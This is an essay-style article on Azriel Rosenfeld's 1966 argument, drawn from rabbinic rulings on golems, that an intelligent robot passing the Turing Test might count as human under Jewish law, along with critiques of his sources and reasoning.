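# Azriel Rosenfeld on Whether a Robot Could Be Human under Jewish Law

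## Rosenfeld and the question he asked

Azriel Rosenfeld (1931–2004) was an American mathematician, a founder of the field of computer vision and an Orthodox rabbi. In the fall of 1966 he published a twelve-page essay, *Religion and the Robot*, in *Tradition*, a journal of Orthodox Jewish thought. In it he asked whether an intelligent machine could have the legal status of a human being under halakhah, Jewish religious law. He concluded that it might, relying mostly on what earlier rabbis had written about artificial men called golems.

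Rosenfeld trained as a rabbi and a mathematician at the same time. Yeshiva University in New York ordained him in 1952 and gave him a Doctor of Hebrew Literature degree in 1955, and Columbia University gave him a doctorate in mathematics in 1957. According to the IEEE Computer Society's prizewinner profile, *Azriel Rosenfeld*, he wrote the first textbook on computer image analysis (1969) and was the founding editor of the field's first journal (1972). The references in his overview of his own career include a survey of the field's literature for every year from 1972 to 1999. He took the same approach in his essays on Jewish law, collecting everything written on a point and then sorting it. The IT History Society's *Azriel Rosenfeld* (2015) says he read the Torah aloud at his synagogue near Washington for many years. The International Conference on Computer Vision now gives an Azriel Rosenfeld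 Award every two years for lifetime contributions to the field.

Sources disagree about which of Rosenfeld's organisations at the University of Maryland began in 1964. The university's *Computer Vision and Machine Perception* says he founded the Center for Automation Research that year, and the Center gives the same date, but so does the Computer Vision Laboratory, one part of the Center, for its own founding. Zelkowitz (2007), in *Maturation of Computer Science Research and Education at the University of Maryland*, mentions only Rosenfeld's "computer vision laboratory" when he describes the 1970s, and he places the Center among the laboratories of 1982 to 1988. Probably vision research at Maryland began in 1964 (Rosenfeld published a twenty-year retrospective of it in 1984) and the Center is a later organisation that adopted the laboratory's founding date. Either way, he was only a couple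 of years into that work when he wrote about robots.

### How Jewish law argues from precedent

Halakhah covers contracts, marriage, inheritance, medicine and homicide as well as worship, so the question of who is a human being can arise in practice. It is based on the commandments of the Hebrew Bible as the rabbis of the Talmud interpreted them. The Talmud, mostly complete by about the sixth century, records legal debates and stories and comments on an older collection of laws called the Mishnah. Later authorities condensed the results into codes. When the codes do not cover a case, someone asks a rabbi, who may write a responsum, a reasoned answer that later authorities can cite as precedent. There is no supreme court over the rabbis, so a responsum's authority depends on its author's standing and on whether other rabbis accept its reasoning.

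*Refrigeration, Resuscitation and the Resurrection* (Rosenfeld, 1967) quotes an example of this reasoning. Someone asked Ya'akov Reischer, an early eighteenth-century rabbi, about a man whose doctors all expected him to die within a day or two. The one remaining treatment might cure him, but if it failed he would die in an hour or two. Reischer first thought they could not use it, because the law values even a dying person's last hours so highly that one may break the Sabbath to prolong them. He then considered a passage in the Talmud in which the rabbis allowed an idolatrous healer to treat a hopeless patient. They suspected that such a healer might kill the patient, but without treatment death was certain. Reischer thought the two cases were alike in the relevant respect, so he permitted the medicine, provided that most of the doctors agreed and a rabbinical authority approved.

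Rosenfeld also used this material to suggest that if a hopeless patient may gamble his last hours on a dangerous drug, perhaps he may also gamble them on being frozen before death, in the hope that someone will one day thaw and cure him. This argument depends on how closely freezing resembles taking the drug. Any such analogy can fail if the resemblance is too weak, including the argument about robots, which reasons from the case of the golem.

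A golem is an artificial man made by a human being. Byron Sherwin writes that in the older rabbinic and mystical texts it usually has a human shape but lacks a human soul, speech and the ability to reproduce. The tradition goes back to a very short story in the Talmud about a made man who could not answer when a rabbi spoke to him, though Charles Rubin (2013) points out that the story does not use the word "golem". According to Rubin, discussion of the golem's place in Jewish law became more common in the early modern period. One question rabbis then took up was whether a golem could count towards a minyan, the quorum of ten that Jewish communal prayer requires (ten adult Jewish men, in Orthodox practice). Answering it requires some view of what a golem is.

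### The essays in *Tradition*

The robot essay was the second of six that Rosenfeld published in the journal on technology and Jewish law:

- *The Sabbath and the Space Age* (Spring 1965 in the journal's archive, Winter 1964 in its editor's note of 1966) is about when an astronaut should keep the Sabbath.
- *Religion and the Robot* (Fall 1966) is about whether an intelligent machine could be human in law.
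- *Refrigeration, Resuscitation and the Resurrection* (Fall 1967) is about freezing the dead for later revival, and whether a frozen man's wife may remarry (he thought not).
- *Generation, Gestation, and Judaism* (Summer 1971) is about who the legal mother is when one woman conceives a child and another gives birth to it (he favoured the first).
- *Judaism and Gene Design* (Fall 1972) is about altering the genes of one's offspring, which Rosenfeld supported even for enhancement, according to Lewis Solomon, in *Sexual issues in Jewish law*.
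- *Human Identity* (Spring 1977) restates the case for the robot and goes on to brain transplants, clones and exact copies of a person.

He also wrote on the heart, the brain and personal identity for a New York medical journal in 1970.

The Sabbath essay shows how Rosenfeld liked to work. An astronaut orbiting over the equator sees the sun set about every ninety minutes. If the Sabbath is every seventh day from sunset to sunset, he would seem to have to rest for ninety minutes out of every 630. To avoid such absurdities, Rosenfeld looked for cases on earth. Passengers on a ship circling the globe at 60 degrees south, at the right speed, would see sunsets 23 or 25 hours apart, and presumably they should still keep every seventh one. People near the poles, where the sun does not set for part of the year, keep a Sabbath of ordinary length by the clock. The ship case seems to make sunset decisive,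 while the polar case seems to make the clock decisive. Rosenfeld reconciled them by proposing that the Sabbath is one in seven of the days the local community lives by, whatever their length. The astronaut therefore follows the clock, and a colonist on Mars follows the Martian day of about twenty-four and a half hours.

He then tested his own rule by imagining a series of planets with days of 24, 22, 20 hours and so on down to 10. People on the first would surely live by the sky and people on the last by the clock, but he did not know where the change would come. He had said at the start that he had no intention of reaching a halakhic decision on any of these problems. The robot essay quotes and compares texts as a responsum does, but there too he issued no ruling, and no one had asked him for one.

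The subjects had some practical relevance, though the intelligent machine remained the most distant case. Rosenfeld opened the 1967 essay with James Bedford, a 73-year-old professor of psychology who had died of cancer that January and whose body had been frozen. The Central Conference of American Rabbis (CCAR), a Reform body, took up a question on the subject the same year in *Freezing Bodies for Later Revival (Cryobiology)* (1967). By 1977, Rosenfeld could write that surgeons had already performed ovary transplants in humans and that the resulting questions about parentage could call for actual rulings.

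### Computers and religion, 1964–1966

Other people were thinking about computers and religion at the time, some with the golem in mind. The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living beings. His last book, *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), discusses points where cybernetics bears on religion, including machines that learn, machines that reproduce themselves, and the division of work between machines and people. In January 1966 Gershom Scholem, the leading historian of Jewish mysticism, published an essay in *Commentary* comparing the legendary golem of Prague with a new computer at the Weizmann Institute in Rehovot, Israel. Scholem had suggested the computer's name, Golem.

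Rosenfeld mentions neither Wiener nor Scholem. The contemporary he does cite is Norman Lamm, an Orthodox rabbi and the founding editor of *Tradition*. Lamm had published a fifty-page essay there, in the Winter 1965–Spring 1966 issue, on what the discovery of intelligent life on other planets would mean for Judaism. His problem was close to Rosenfeld's, since both concern a creature that has a mind but is not descended from Adam. Wiener and Scholem compared the golem to the computer, Wiener to make points about ethics and Scholem about the history of an idea. Rosenfeld treated the golem as case law and asked what the rabbis' rulings on it implied for a machine.

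### The robot's claim

Rosenfeld began with the state of the art, and firmly denied that the computers then in use could think. He wrote that artificial intelligence had been "somewhat oversold, in both popular and technical circles", because its aims were so sensational. He allowed that it had made real progress in ten years. Computers could now play a good game of checkers, hold simple conversations on a limited range of subjects, and learn to classify patterns, which was close to his own line of work. But he thought an intelligent computer was still a long way off. This was a cautious view for its day. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, had predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do.

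Still, Rosenfeld saw no reason in principle why it could not happen. Such a computer might have to be as complex as a human brain, which was many orders of magnitude more complex than any machine of the time, but he considered this "merely a matter of degree". He thought the problem might look much less far-fetched in a few decades.

Rosenfeld defined success using the test that the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In Rosenfeld's version, an interrogator converses with the computer by teletype, and the computer responds as though it were a human being. The computer counts as intelligent if the interrogator never finds out that he is talking to a machine, "no matter how long and how ingeniously he tries". For the rest of the essay, "robot" means a computing machine that can pass this test, whether or not it has arms, legs or a metal body. Rosenfeld calls an artificial human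 made of biological material an "android", and he notes that the first robots in fiction, in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, were really androids.

Rosenfeld's condition is severe because it requires a machine that no questioner could ever expose, however long and ingeniously they tried. Turing predicted only that, by about 2000, an average questioner would have no better than a 70 percent chance of telling machine from human after five minutes. A program that gets through a short chat undetected is therefore not yet a robot in Rosenfeld's sense. At this point he does little to defend the test beyond calling it perhaps the most reasonable solution to the problem of defining intelligence.

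Rosenfeld thought such a machine would almost certainly demand civil rights, union hours and the vote. He gave it a line adapted from Shylock's speech in *The Merchant of Venice*: "Hath not a robot... dimensions, senses, affections, passions?" It would also claim to have free will and an immortal soul. He argued that science could not refute this claim, because no physical instrument detects a soul. He then asked whether religion could refute it, and specifically whether anyone could conceivably accept a robot that asked to become a proselyte, or convert to Judaism.

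Rosenfeld does not treat the robot's claim to have a soul as evidence that it has one. A machine that can talk exactly like a person will say it has a soul, whether or not it has one, because people say they do. The claim serves to put the matter before a rabbi, who then has to find some ground for his answer. "It is only a machine" would be a ground only if the law somewhere disqualifies machines.

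Rosenfeld never answers the question about conversion. He does not discuss the rites it would involve (immersion in water, and circumcision for a male), and he does not mention the would-be convert again after the opening pages. Presumably this is because only a human being can convert, so he first has to determine whether the robot is human under Jewish law.

Rosenfeld took up the question in 1966, when such a machine was still far off, because he thought the religious issue was fundamental enough to deserve careful thought long before anyone had to act on it. He supported this with a Talmudic maxim, left in Aramaic, which means roughly that in a matter of biblical law one raises objections first and acts afterwards. He does not quote the maxim's second half, under which one acts first and objects later if a rule has only rabbinic authority. By choosing the first half, he placed the status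 of robots among the weightier questions, where a mistake is serious enough that people should debate the matter before building the machine.

He then restated the problem in general terms: "How is 'man' defined for religious purposes?" The robot was one case. Others were a person whose body parts, or even brain, had been replaced by machinery, a baby grown from synthetic sperm and egg, a cross between a human and an ape, and a dolphin, if dolphins prove as intelligent as people. His practical test throughout was whether killing the creature is murder. If it is, the creature is halakhically human, meaning that it has the legal status of a human being. He considered whether human parentage, human form or intelligence entitles a creature to this protection.

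## Human form, human parentage and intelligence as tests

Much of Rosenfeld's argument involves asking separately whether parentage, form and intelligence are sufficient for being human and whether they are necessary. A feature is sufficient if everything that has it is human, and necessary if nothing without it can be human. Human form is not sufficient, because a statue has it and is not a person. This does not settle whether human form is necessary.

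He presumed that a child of human parents is human, and asked whether the reverse also holds, so that only someone "born of woman" can be human. If it does, robots, androids and dolphins have little hope. But the requirement runs into trouble at the beginning of the human line. Anyone who accepts evolution must suppose that some human child once had ape parents, and in the traditional account everyone descends from Adam, who had no parents at all. (A defender could answer that God made Adam, and that no engineer is in that position.)

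The case for form starts from Genesis, where God creates Adam in his own image. Rosenfeld thought a creature might need a human shape to count as human, though he did not take the verse literally, since God has no body. This test would exclude a dolphin but not an android, and perhaps not even a robot with a human-shaped shell.

### Speech as the sign of a soul

Rosenfeld looked for a visible sign of the soul, because having a soul is the most obvious religious definition of a human being but no one can observe one. He found that sign, speech, in the Targum, the ancient Aramaic translation of the Torah. Where the Hebrew says Adam became "a living soul", the Targum says "a speaking spirit". Classical writers likewise divided the world into silent things (inanimate matter), growing things (plants), living things (animals) and speaking things (people). The Hebrew term for the human class is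 *medaber*, "speaker", but it does not include parrots. Rosenfeld cited Rashi, the eleventh-century commentator, for the view that the term means intelligence and speech together.

This is why Rosenfeld thought the old definition came very close to Turing's Test, in which a machine shows its intelligence by conversing. The two are similar, but he relied on the similarity rather heavily. Rashi was explaining what Adam had that the animals lacked, not proposing a way to test strangers. Rosenfeld also concluded only that if intelligence is the visible manifestation of a soul, then perhaps androids, robots and even dolphins have souls, and he gave no argument that it is.

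Rosenfeld also did not settle how much intelligence is enough. In 1977 he wrote that chimpanzees who had learned to form simple sentences in sign language were presumably not intelligent in the required sense, and he asked where to draw the line. The answer could matter a great deal for a dolphin, but it hardly matters for a robot that no questioner can ever expose, since such a robot would be past any plausible line.

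### What the right to kill shows

Rosenfeld's murder test was practical because legal texts seldom define a human being but often discuss whom one may kill. He also used it in reverse, reasoning that if one may lawfully kill a creature, it is not human.

Taken literally, the reverse rule is false. J. David Bleich, in *Abortion in Halakhic Literature*, describes the law of pursuit, under which a bystander must stop a would-be killer, by killing him if necessary, even though the pursuer is human. Bleich also cites Yechezkel Landau, an eighteenth-century authority, on killings that are forbidden but are not murder. These include killing a person who already has a fatal injury and killing a foetus, which Landau considered an odious offence but not homicide.

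So the test needs a narrower reading. A creature is human if killing it is murder, and not human if anyone may kill it at will even though it threatens no one and has done nothing wrong. The test can't classify creatures whose killing is wrong in some other way, but most of Rosenfeld's precedents clearly fit one of the first two cases.

### Births without human form

Human shape can vary a good deal without raising a legal question about whether someone is human. Rosenfeld pointed to the long list of blemishes that bar a priest from serving in the Temple but don't make him less than human, and to a Talmudic discussion of people with two heads, in which no one doubts that they are human.

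The best evidence that form is necessary comes from the Mishnah (Niddah 3:2), which discusses a woman's ritual impurity after childbirth. This impurity lasts longer for a girl than for a boy. If what she delivers looks like a fish or a grasshopper, she is impure only if there was blood. If it looks like an animal or bird, Rabbi Meir counts it as a boy or a girl, according to its sex. The sages disagree, holding that anything without human form is not a child. Rosenfeld noticed that they denied there was a child, rather than merely calling the woman pure. This seems to imply that even the offspring of a human mother needs human form to be human. The Talmud explains that "human form" here refers to the face.

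Eleazar Fleckeles of Prague (1754–1826) had to decide whether this applied to a living baby. A woman had given birth to a boy with a sort of large red crown on his head, red eyes high on his forehead and a crooked mouth directly beneath them. The rest of his body was human. The rabbi who wrote to Fleckeles cited the Mishnah and suggested that they might let the child die. Fleckeles replied that the sages were speaking only about the mother's impurity, and that harming the boy or indirectly causing his death was murder. Rosenfeld concluded that the child was certainly human, and that a creature born to a human mother therefore does not need human form to be human.

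The Hebrew of the Mishnah supports Fleckeles more than Rosenfeld's translation suggests. Rosenfeld translates the verb as "give birth", but it means "miscarry", as the notes to the Jerusalem Talmud, Niddah 3:2, point out. On that reading, the sages were classifying something already dead and had no reason to consider whether anyone was allowed to kill it. Neis (2017), in *The Reproduction of Species*, likewise finds that the early rabbis developed their idea of the human within the laws of menstrual purity and Temple sacrifice, which are separate from the law of homicide.

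Rosenfeld said that no one had disputed Fleckeles's decision since, which was probably fair in 1966. Bleich states the same rule without reservation, but *Peri- and Neo-Natology* (Reisner 1995), a responsum for the Conservative movement, departs from it in part. Later authorities had declined to apply the Mishnah's distinctions because "we are not expert" in judging forms. Reisner answered that doctors now are. He would let them stop treating newborns with the gravest defects, such as anencephaly, in which the baby has no developed brain. But he classed these infants as dying human beings and refused to say that they had never been live births, because surgeons could then take their organs while they were alive. His exception is therefore consistent with Rosenfeld's point. In one respect it strengthens that point, because an anencephalic baby lacks any prospect of intelligence as well as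 a normal form, while Fleckeles's case involved only form.

In 1977 Rosenfeld added a passage from the Jerusalem Talmud, the version of the Talmud compiled in the land of Israel. In it, an objector mocks Rabbi Meir's view by supposing that a woman bears something like a raven, which perches at the top of a palm tree. The objector asks whether one calls up to it to come and marry its dead brother's widow, as the law requires of a brother when a man dies childless. Rabbi Mana replies that the sages' view, which goes by the face, has equally absurd results. A creature with a human body and an animal's face could be standing and reading from the Torah and be told, "Come and be slaughtered," while an animal with a human face could be ploughing a field and be summoned to marry a dead brother's widow.

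Rosenfeld concluded from the passage that it is absurd to judge by the face whether a creature is human, and he used this to argue that a human body with an animal's brain would not be a human being. The passage is good evidence against relying on faces, but only weak evidence for intelligence as a test. Rabbi Mana does not say that the creature is human because it can read. It also has a human mother, so parentage alone would protect it under Fleckeles's ruling. And according to the notes to the passage, both examples are impossible consequences, meant to show that the Mishnah concerns only stillbirths.

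The Talmud's brief discussion of a creature of human form inside an animal mother bears on whether form is enough to make something human. The rabbis discuss only whether one may eat the unborn offspring if someone slaughters the mother. Rosenfeld found no suggestion that it would be human if born alive.

### People without legal competence

A newborn cannot reason or talk, but killing a day-old baby is murder, according to a Mishnah quoted in Yeshivat Chovevei Torah's *Abortion in Halakha*. A test for being human could therefore require at most the potential for intelligence. Rosenfeld found one authority who seemed to require that potential.

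Jacob Hagiz (1620–1674) headed a yeshiva in Jerusalem and, according to Posen Library's *Jacob Ḥagiz*, took an interest in philosophy and medicine. He wrote about two legal classes of people, the *heresh* and the *shoteh*, whom Rosenfeld calls the "deaf-mute" and the "idiot", following the usage of his day. Stein Hain (2024), in *The Curious Case of the Exempt*, explains that the *heresh* neither hears nor speaks, the *shoteh* is not of sound mind, and the law groups both with minors as people who lack the understanding needed to act for themselves. The Talmud's signs of a *shoteh*, which Sefaria's *Disability in Jewish Texts* quotes, are going out alone at night, sleeping in a cemetery and tearing one's clothes.

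These categories are historical and do not describe deaf or mentally ill people as such. Rabbis still argue about how broadly they apply. In *Giyur Heresh*, Uri Betzalel Fisher (2026) considers a twenty-year-old who neither hears nor speaks and whose father wants him to convert with the family. Fisher reports that later authorities disagree about a deaf person who has learned to speak at a special school, and he asks whether the old category still applies when people can communicate by signing.

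Hagiz reasoned that such people are not responsible for keeping the commandments, so someone who kills them is not culpable, and one may not break the Sabbath to save them. In his view, they count as "man" only because their shape could lead someone to mistake them for true men, as could happen with an ape. But he found it difficult to regard a deaf-mute as an animal, since a deaf-mute has at least weak intelligence, and he said the matter needed further study.

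This is ugly, but it is roughly what follows from applying the definition of man as *medaber* strictly. The law conceived of the *heresh* as lacking both speech and understanding, which Rashi took to set Adam apart. Hagiz's doubt is therefore a good test of whether the definition has legal force against people born of human parents.

Yisrael Meir ha-Kohen, in the *Mishnah Berurah*, his widely used commentary on daily and Sabbath law, wrote that of course one breaks the Sabbath to save such people, that murdering them carries the death penalty, and that he could not understand Hagiz's doubt. Rosenfeld does record that another commentary, the *Minchat Chinukh*, cites Hagiz without objecting. But older texts also count against Hagiz. Under a rule quoted on Sefaria, whoever injures a deaf-mute, a *shoteh* or a minor is liable. And while Hagiz compared these people to apes, the twelfth-century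 critic known as the Ra'avad had contrasted them with apes in his gloss on Maimonides's *Blessings* 6:13. There he rejects the idea that an ape may pour the water for ritual hand-washing. He asks how an ape could come under the law of man, and says that the acts of a deaf-mute, a *shoteh* or a child have legal effect, while an ape's have none.

### Wild men and sea people

So far, every creature that counted as human had human parents. Rosenfeld next asked whether any natural creature without human parents had ever counted as human, and found two borderline candidates.

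The *adnei ha-sadeh* appears in the Mishnah (Kilayim 8:5) as a wild animal, though Rabbi Yosi holds that its dead body causes impurity as a human corpse does. Its legal status can thus resemble a human being's on one point but not on others. Several commentators describe it as human in form in every respect. Maimonides adds that it makes sounds like human speech which no one can understand, and a later commentator suggests that it is the orangutan. The commentators also describe how people hunt and kill it, without considering this murder, so it is not human by the killing test. Little follows from this about intelligent creatures, since on Maimonides's account the *adnei ha-sadeh* is in much the same position as the parrot.

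The legal status of the *dulfanim* is less clear. According to the Talmud (Bekhorot 8a), they "procreate like humans", which may mean only that dolphins are mammals. Rabbi Yehudah identifies them as sea people. In the version of the text used by Rashi and the Tosafot (medieval glosses), one Hebrew letter is different, and the *dulfanim* interbreed with humans. Rashi took them to be half man and half fish. No one seems to have asked about the status of the offspring. The *dulfanim* intrigued Rosenfeld because scientists at the time suspected that dolphins might be as intelligent as people, but he admitted that he had neither evidence that a *dulfan* could be legally human nor a definite statement that it could not.

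He did think it unlikely that any land creature could be, because the Talmud's rabbis would surely have mentioned it. The strength of this argument from silence depends on how much the rabbis knew. They lived among land animals and legislated about them constantly. They knew much less about the sea, as the mermen suggest, so their silence is weaker evidence there, and it is almost no evidence about creatures on other planets.

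### The hard cases

Rosenfeld listed his hard cases as open questions at the start of the essay and did not go back through them one by one. His criteria apply to them as follows.

| Creature | Human parents | Human form | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer holding a recording of a person's brain | No, though the original person had them | No | Yes |
| Baby from synthetic sperm and egg | No | Yes | Potentially |
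| Ape–human hybrid | One | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Dolphin | No | No | Supposed for the sake of argument |
| Robot | No | Only if its makers choose | Yes, by definition |

Rosenfeld's 1977 argument implies that a computer holding a recording of a person's brain cannot claim to be that person, and so to have human parents. It must make its claim to be human as a robot. A recording is only a "blueprint", he wrote, and anyone reconstructed from it is a new individual. If the recording process destroys the original, that person has been murdered, even if an identical copy appears at once. If machinery sustains a living brain that can communicate, however, the person is certainly still alive.

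Whether a human-animal hybrid counts as human probably depends on which parent is the mother. Fleckeles's ruling, as Bleich states it, protects the child of a human mother, however deformed, while Rosenfeld took the offspring of an animal mother not to be human. Neither precedent was about real hybrids, though. In the Tosefta, an early companion to the Mishnah, the sages deny that humans and animals can conceive by each other, which is hard to reconcile with Rashi's *dulfanim*.

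The synthetic baby is the hardest case for the parentage test. It is physically indistinguishable from any other baby and lacks only parents. Anyone who holds that human parentage is necessary has to say that this child is not human and that killing it is not murder. Few people would want to say so, but if they drop the requirement for the baby, they can no longer use it to rule out the dolphin or the robot.

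By this point Rosenfeld had established that human parentage is sufficient for human status, that human form is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that intelligence is not necessary for anyone born of human parents. It remained open whether human parentage is also necessary, because none of these rulings concerned an intelligent creature without human parents.

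## The golem precedent and the case for an intelligent robot

To find rulings on a manlike being that no one had given birth to, Rosenfeld turned to the golem. The story behind those rulings fills only a few lines of the Talmud (Sanhedrin 65b). Rava, a fourth-century Babylonian rabbi, remarks that the righteous could create a world if they wished, and that only sin separates them from God. He then makes a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to the man and gets no answer. Zeira says, "You were created by one of our colleagues. Return to your dust!" (translation from Posen Library's *The Righteous Create Beings*, 2025). The passage then describes two rabbis who study *Sefer Yetzirah*, the mystical Book of Creation, every Sabbath eve, get a calf that way, and eat it.

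Rosenfeld translated Zeira's remark as "Are you artificial?", which suggests that Zeira realized the man was artificial because he did not speak. But Bleich (1998), in *Survey of Recent Halakhic Periodical Literature*, an article on cloning, argues that Zeira must have known beforehand, since otherwise he could not have ruled out that the man was mute. Bleich presumes that Zeira would have spared the creature if it had been able to speak.

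Commentators disagreed about how Rava made his golem. Rashi thought he used *Sefer Yetzirah*, and another commentator suggested magic, which is permissible for instruction. Shem Tov ibn Shaprut, in fourteenth-century Spain, suggested first an illusion and then a figure of dust that Rava made to look like a man by natural means. The dust figure reminded Rosenfeld of the dancing doll in *Tales of Hoffmann*. Given so many explanations, he saw little reason for the law to treat golems differently according to how they were made. The golem is therefore a precedent for computers, but at first an unfavourable one. Zeira destroyed Rava's golem, so by Rosenfeld's murder test it was not human, and it would seem that a robot is not human either.

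### Ashkenazi's responsum

The legal discussion began with Zvi Ashkenazi (1658–1718), the Hakham Zvi, whose ancestor Elijah of Chelm, according to family tradition, had made a golem. In *Chakham Tzvi.93*, Ashkenazi asked whether a golem could count towards a minyan. The verse in which God is "sanctified within the children of Israel" suggested that it could not, since a golem is not obviously one of them. But the Talmud says that whoever raises an orphan counts as the parent, and the Bible credits Michal with five sons whom her sister had borne, because Michal brought them up. Ashkenazi reasoned that making a man might count in the same way, since the handiwork of the righteous is their progeny. Rava's golem would then be like Rava's child, and therefore a Jew.

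He decided against the golem because Zeira had destroyed it. Zeira should not have done so if it had been of any use, even as the tenth man at prayer.

Ashkenazi also had to explain why Zeira had not committed murder. He relied on Genesis 9:6, usually translated "Whoever sheds the blood of man, by man shall his blood be shed". The Hebrew for "by man" can also mean "within man", and the Talmud uses that reading to forbid killing a foetus, a man within a man. Ashkenazi took the verse to cover only a human being formed inside another, in a mother's womb, and Rava's man was not formed that way.

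Rosenfeld's summary differs from the responsum on two points. He reported that Ashkenazi inferred from the killing that the golem was not human, but Ashkenazi inferred only that it was no use for a minyan. Rosenfeld also reported a suggestion that there might be no death penalty for murdering a golem, while Ashkenazi's Hebrew makes the stronger claim that the prohibition of bloodshed does not apply at all. This is a problem for Rosenfeld because, under his murder test, Ashkenazi's reading of the verse means that nothing that did not grow in a womb counts as human, however intelligent it is.

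Ashkenazi's son Jacob Emden thought the answer to the minyan question was obvious. He wrote that a deaf-mute, an "idiot" and a child do not count towards a minyan, even though they are Jews and killing them is a crime. Rava's man had even less claim to be counted, since he had no intelligence at all. Emden compared Rava's sending him to Zeira to the way people train dogs to go on errands, and called him "no more than an animal in human shape".

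### The argument from the rabbis' reasons

Rosenfeld built his case on the reasons that Emden and others gave. It runs as follows:

1. The rabbis who commented on Ashkenazi's ruling agreed that Rava's golem was not human, and they looked for further reasons to exclude it.
2. None of them gave as a reason that it lacked human parents.
3. Nearly all of them gave as a reason that it lacked intelligence.
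4. An intelligent golem "might well have been regarded as human", and a robot would be one, since by definition it could have conversed with Rabbi Zeira.

Besides Ashkenazi, Rosenfeld names the rabbis Emden, Joseph of Amsterdam, Judah Leib Katz, Chaim Joseph David Azulai, and the author of *Mar'it ha-Ayin*. But Bleich attributes that book to Azulai, so Rosenfeld seems to have counted him twice. The argument that Bleich attributes to Katz does not concern intelligence. In the Talmud, Rabbi Eliezer frees a slave to complete a quorum, and Katz inferred that a golem would not have counted, since Eliezer would otherwise have made one. Azulai replied that freeing a slave is easier than making a golem, which takes a great deal of preparation. This leaves three rabbis who mentioned intelligence.

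Their silence about parents is some evidence that they did not think it absurd to treat a golem's maker as a father. Ashkenazi's case for counting the golem rested on that possibility, so they had an obvious opportunity to object. But Emden thought his own reason was decisive, so he did not need a second. Ashkenazi had also already mentioned the womb in connection with killing, and rabbis adding to his reasons did not have to repeat it.

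It also matters that they were discussing a minyan. Emden's comparison of the golem to a deaf-mute shows that lack of understanding keeps people out of a minyan without making them any less human. Emden did go on to deny that the golem was human, citing Abraham Azulai, a seventeenth-century kabbalist who held that destroying one is no sin. But neither the deaf-mute nor the golem has legal understanding, so its absence alone can't explain why one may destroy only the golem. Perhaps Emden meant that the golem had even less understanding. The more obvious difference is that the deaf-mute has human parents, and if that was Emden's reason, he relied on parentage without mentioning it.

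Rosenfeld's conclusion does not follow from his premises, even if they are all true. If the golem was excluded for lack of intelligence, then a creature of its kind needs intelligence to be included, but intelligence may not be enough. A twelve-year-old boy does not count towards an Orthodox minyan because he is too young, but many people over thirteen do not count either. Rosenfeld allowed for this in 1966 by writing "might well".

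Other readers think Ashkenazi required birth outright. Jewish Journal's *Of Monsters and Minyans* (2025) quotes his biographer Yosie Levine, who summarises the ruling as denying human life to any artificial being "unless and until it issues from a human womb". Navon (2025) reads him the same way in *AI Personhood from the Perspective of Jewish Philosophy*. He considers the view an anomaly but names three later rabbis who repeated it. One of them, Daniel Tirani, apparently did so in the passage that Rosenfeld cites for what *Mar'it ha-Ayin* says about golems. If so, a rabbi whose work Rosenfeld had consulted did give the reason that Rosenfeld found missing.

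The womb requirement is poorly supported, which helps Rosenfeld. Gershon Leiner, a nineteenth-century Hasidic leader, objected that it would have allowed anyone to murder Adam, who had no mother. *A Made Man* (Biberfeld, 2020) cites a Talmudic account in which Adam was a golem until God breathed a soul into him. Bleich adds that the Talmud reads "a man within a man" into the verse to extend the law of murder to foetuses, and that this reading does not limit the law to those who were once foetuses. The verse also belongs to the laws given to Noah, which bind all humanity, while the prohibition of murder for Jews rests on other verses.

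Jewish Link (2025) objects more broadly that all these arguments depend on aggadic passages, the Talmud's stories and sayings, which no one has to take literally. On this view, the golem rulings are an intellectual exercise rather than serious legal analysis. This is a fair warning about how much the rulings can support, but the *Mishnah Berurah* cites Ashkenazi on counting a golem, so at least one major authority thought the question belonged in a practical commentary.

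### Whether anyone could make a golem that speaks

Rosenfeld's conclusion matters only if someone could make an intelligent golem, and some of his sources thought no one could. Samuel Eidels (1555–1631), known as the Maharsha, explained that Rava's man could not answer because Rava "could not create the power of the soul, which is speech". Readers often take this to mean that no human being could. Two of the three rabbis who rested their case on intelligence also thought that no golem would ever have it. Joseph of Amsterdam wrote that the wise can create life force but not intelligence, and Azulai held that only God can give reason.

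Rosenfeld answered by citing the *Yad Ramah*, a commentary by Meir Abulafia (1170–1244). Abulafia wrote only that Rava "was not aided from above" to give his man speech, which leaves open the possibility that someone else might be. Rosenfeld suggested waiting to see what artificial intelligence research would accomplish before deciding the point.

Waiting helps only if speech is evidence of a soul. Someone who holds that God alone gives souls can conclude that a talking machine has none. This conclusion is harder for Eidels to reach than for Azulai, because Eidels identified speech with the soul's power and treated its absence as the sign that something was missing.

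The tradition does include a golem that talks. In medieval texts that Bleich quotes, the prophet Jeremiah and Ben Sira study *Sefer Yetzirah* together for three years and create a man. The man warns them that people will start to worship the makers of men in place of God, and tells them how to undo him by reversing the letters they had used. They do so, and he turns to ashes. This golem could have conversed with Rabbi Zeira, yet no one in the story wonders whether destroying him is murder. The texts don't refute Rosenfeld, since they are mystical rather than legal and the golem asked to be destroyed. But they show that people could imagine an intelligent golem without assuming that the law protected him.

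### The stronger claim of 1977

In *Human Identity*, Rosenfeld had a much better source, Leiner's *Sidrei Taharot*, which a colleague had pointed out to him. It considers whether a dead golem causes ritual impurity as a human corpse does. Leiner thought it should, since the creations of the righteous are called "man", but he then had to explain why Zeira was allowed to destroy one. Drawing on Rava's remark about sin, he answered that a person entirely free of sin could make a true and complete man, but Rava was not free of sin, so his golem was incomplete. Leiner wrote that even a mute has the basic power of speech and only his mouth fails him, whereas the golem lacked the power altogether and was an animal in human form. If the righteous did make a complete man, he would have the legal status of a true man in everything, including counting toward the minyan, as though God had created him.

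Leiner's explicit statement that a made man could be fully human is the clearest support Rosenfeld found. The maker had to be sinless, but Rosenfeld wrote that this condition "presumably" applies only to making golems by supernatural means, not to advanced technology.

Righteousness can reasonably be set aside as a limit on who is able to build a robot, since people don't need to be righteous to build a computer. But Ashkenazi also relied on righteousness when he argued that a golem might be its maker's child, because the handiwork *of the righteous* is their progeny. Leiner began from the same idea. If ordinary engineers build the robot, Rosenfeld avoids the obstacle but may also lose the reason for treating manufacture as a substitute for parentage.

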